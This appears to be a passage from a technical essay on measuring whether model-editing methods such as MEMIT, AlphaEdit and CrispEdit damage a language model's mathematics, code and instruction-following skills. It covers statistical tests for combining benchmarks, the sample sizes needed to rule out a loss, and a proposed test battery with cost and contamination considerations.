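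Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. The first pools all the changed answers, which works best when damage is spread evenly. The second computes $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ for each benchmark, takes the largest value, and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. The simulation is needed because the worst of several results can look like harm through bad luck alone. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two. The simulated maximum is the natural choice for editing, because an edit method can ruin mathematical performance while leaving MMLU scores unchanged.

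Some answers change even if nobody edits the model. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unedited Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, 1.3% of its results flipped between right and wrong, and changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the same rates would mean two to five changed results. Random sampling adds more noise. *evalci* (2026) points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Generating ten programs per problem reduces this noise, but the ten results for each problem aren't independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a single unit.

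### When no detected loss means no loss

Papers on model editing often claim that an edit did no harm, which takes stronger evidence than failing to find a loss. A test of twenty problems, for example, would rarely detect a loss even if there was one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the sources had stated beforehand how large a difference would count as negligible.

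If the true change is zero, the number of items needed to rule out a loss larger than $m$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of items whose result changes in either direction. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose loss is exactly $m$, and an 80% chance of passing one with no loss. Singh presents the formula for ruling out a difference in both directions, which would take nearly 40% more items for the same 80% chance. For an edited model only a loss matters, so the formula fits as it stands.

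At the change rates Singh found in compressed models, ruling out a loss of more than 2 points requires 1,184 items on GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU. The complete GSM8K test, with 1,319 problems, is just large enough. A sample of 200 GSM8K problems can rule out only losses above about 5 points. Singh gives no rate for HumanEval, but if 14 of its 164 results change, as in the example above, the smallest margin is 5.7 points. Adding MBPP's 500 test problems would reduce it to about 3. Edited models may change more of their answers than compressed ones do, which would widen all these margins.

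A precise test of the wrong skill doesn't help. Sequential fine-tuning would probably pass a 2-point limit on MMLU with room to spare.

Singh also compared two popular compression methods that, much like AlphaEdit, use a sample of text to decide what to preserve. Singh repeated each comparison with five random samples, giving both methods the same sample each time. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample alone changed which method came out ahead. A ranking of editing methods by small differences could be just as fragile if it is based on one preservation set and one order of edits.

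### A proposed test set

The nearest existing design is Wang and colleagues' RLSEdit experiment, which could detect a difference between language understanding and code but not explain it. The set of tests proposed below could explain such a difference, but nobody has run it yet.

The central part is a set of mathematics questions, each given in two forms. The model picks the letter of the right answer from four options in one form and writes a full solution in the other. Because the topic and the numbers are identical, a gap in scores between the two forms can't come from a difference in subject matter, whereas a gap between MMLU and GSM8K can.

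Because GSM8K problems take several steps, an 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer immediately with a letter might do little better than guess, even before editing. At least half of the questions should therefore need only one step, such as how many forms a clerk files in 3 hours at 12 an hour. The wrong options should be plausible mistakes, such as 15, which comes from adding the numbers instead of multiplying them.

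For code, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ would provide the problems, and each program would get one score for compiling and another for passing the tests. The set would also include IFEval, along with SST, RTE and MMLU to link the results to older papers. The possible explanations then predict different patterns:

| What editing damaged | Mathematics, letter | Mathematics, written | Code compiles | Code passes | IFEval |
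|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation itself | Falls | Falls | Holds | Falls slightly | Holds |
| Accuracy over long answers | Holds | Falls, most on long solutions | Falls slightly | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Answer format, or the ability to stop | Holds | Falls at every length | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Skills that the preservation text doesn't cover | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls, even on short functions | Holds |
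| The whole model | Falls to chance | Zero | Near zero | Zero | Near its floor |

Real results will be harder to interpret because an edit can do several of these things at once. Damage to format and damage to long answers are the hardest to tell apart. Scoring each solution with both a strict and a lenient extraction rule would help separate them. Adding Python to the preservation text would show whether poor coverage had lowered the code scores.

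The number of edits before each check needs as much attention as the choice of tests. Llama 2 began to fail at mathematics between 50 and 100 MEMIT edits, and checks 2,000 edits apart could not show this. Checks at 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 edits would cover both early and late damage. Because every check uses the same problems, a statistical model that estimates each problem's difficulty could combine all the results. The US standards agency NIST used such statistical models to evaluate 22 leading language models in 2026 and found that this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

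Two controls would show whether the test set works. The first is to test the unedited model twice, so that the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument*, a 2026 method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, includes the same kind of comparison, using two samples from one model. The second is to test a model ruined by MEMIT, which should fail every test. Any test it passes should be removed from the set.

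A method would then count as safe up to a given number of edits if enough of its edits work and if, on every test, the data rule out a loss larger than the stated limit. Reasonable starting limits might be 2 points for MMLU and GSM8K and 4 points for code. The comparison should be run with at least three preservation samples and three orderings of the edits.

### Cost, contamination, prompts and difficulty

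The most obvious objection to a wider set of tests is the time they take. Running all of GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP and IFEval would take roughly half a million tokens of output per check. A data-centre GPU that handles many prompts at once can produce perhaps 1,000 tokens a second with a model of this size, so one check would take about eight minutes and six would take under an hour. That adds little to the hours that AlphaEdit needs for 3,000 edits. The tests would take much longer than editing with CrispEdit, but only because CrispEdit made the same number of edits in four minutes.

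Researchers can also shorten a test. Kübler and colleagues ran an unedited model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. The result never changed on 5,604 questions. Dropping these nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed in two compressed models. For editing, a shortened set would suit the intermediate checks, but the last check should use every problem. Shortening removes questions the unedited model always got right as well as those it always got wrong, and new failures on the easy ones would be a sign of serious damage.

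The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group with ten government members, advises testers in *Best Practice* (2026) to balance the number of items against their budget. The guidance says researchers have yet to settle whether cheaper versions of a test are acceptable.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, is a bigger problem for absolute scores than for retention, the share of its score a model keeps after editing. GSM8K and HumanEval have been public since 2021, so models may have trained on them, but a score inflated before editing may well be inflated afterward too. The bias doesn't cancel completely, because small changes to the weights might leave memorized programs intact even if the model can no longer write new ones, or might disturb memorized text more than general skill.

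The International Network recommends keeping test questions or answers private. NIST launched a program on that principle in July 2026, but it starts with models that process images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Editing researchers can more easily change the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and calculate new answers. They should also keep test problems out of the preservation set, because a method that preserves a model's outputs on GSM8K questions would naturally do well on GSM8K.

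The most serious objection is that scores are sensitive to prompts and scoring rules, which can produce differences as large as the damage itself. Singh scored the same GSM8K answers with two extraction rules and got 23.2% and 56.6%. Kübler and colleagues had to omit a mathematics test for a 70-billion-parameter model because a parsing problem put even the original model's score near zero.

The International Network advises using the same scoring in every comparison but being more flexible with prompts, since a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about its abilities. An edited model might need more help than the original to produce a readable solution. One approach is to test both versions with a bare question and again with eight worked examples. If the edited model scores lower on the bare question but the examples restore its score, the skill has survived, although users who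 type bare questions will still get worse answers.

Some tests are so hard for a model that its score has little room to fall after editing. The six Pythia models that Li and colleagues edited, which range from 160 million to 12 billion weights, scored about 5% or less on GSM8K. There is therefore little evidence that their conclusion, that larger models suffer fewer side effects, applies to mathematics. This is much less of a problem with newer models. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, which is smaller than three of the Pythia models, scored 58% before editing.

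A test can also be too easy, or a poor measure for a given model. A practical rule would be to run every test on the unedited model first and drop any test on which the model scores less than 20 points above chance. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this rule would have removed TruthfulQA from the CrispEdit comparison and kept the other four tests.
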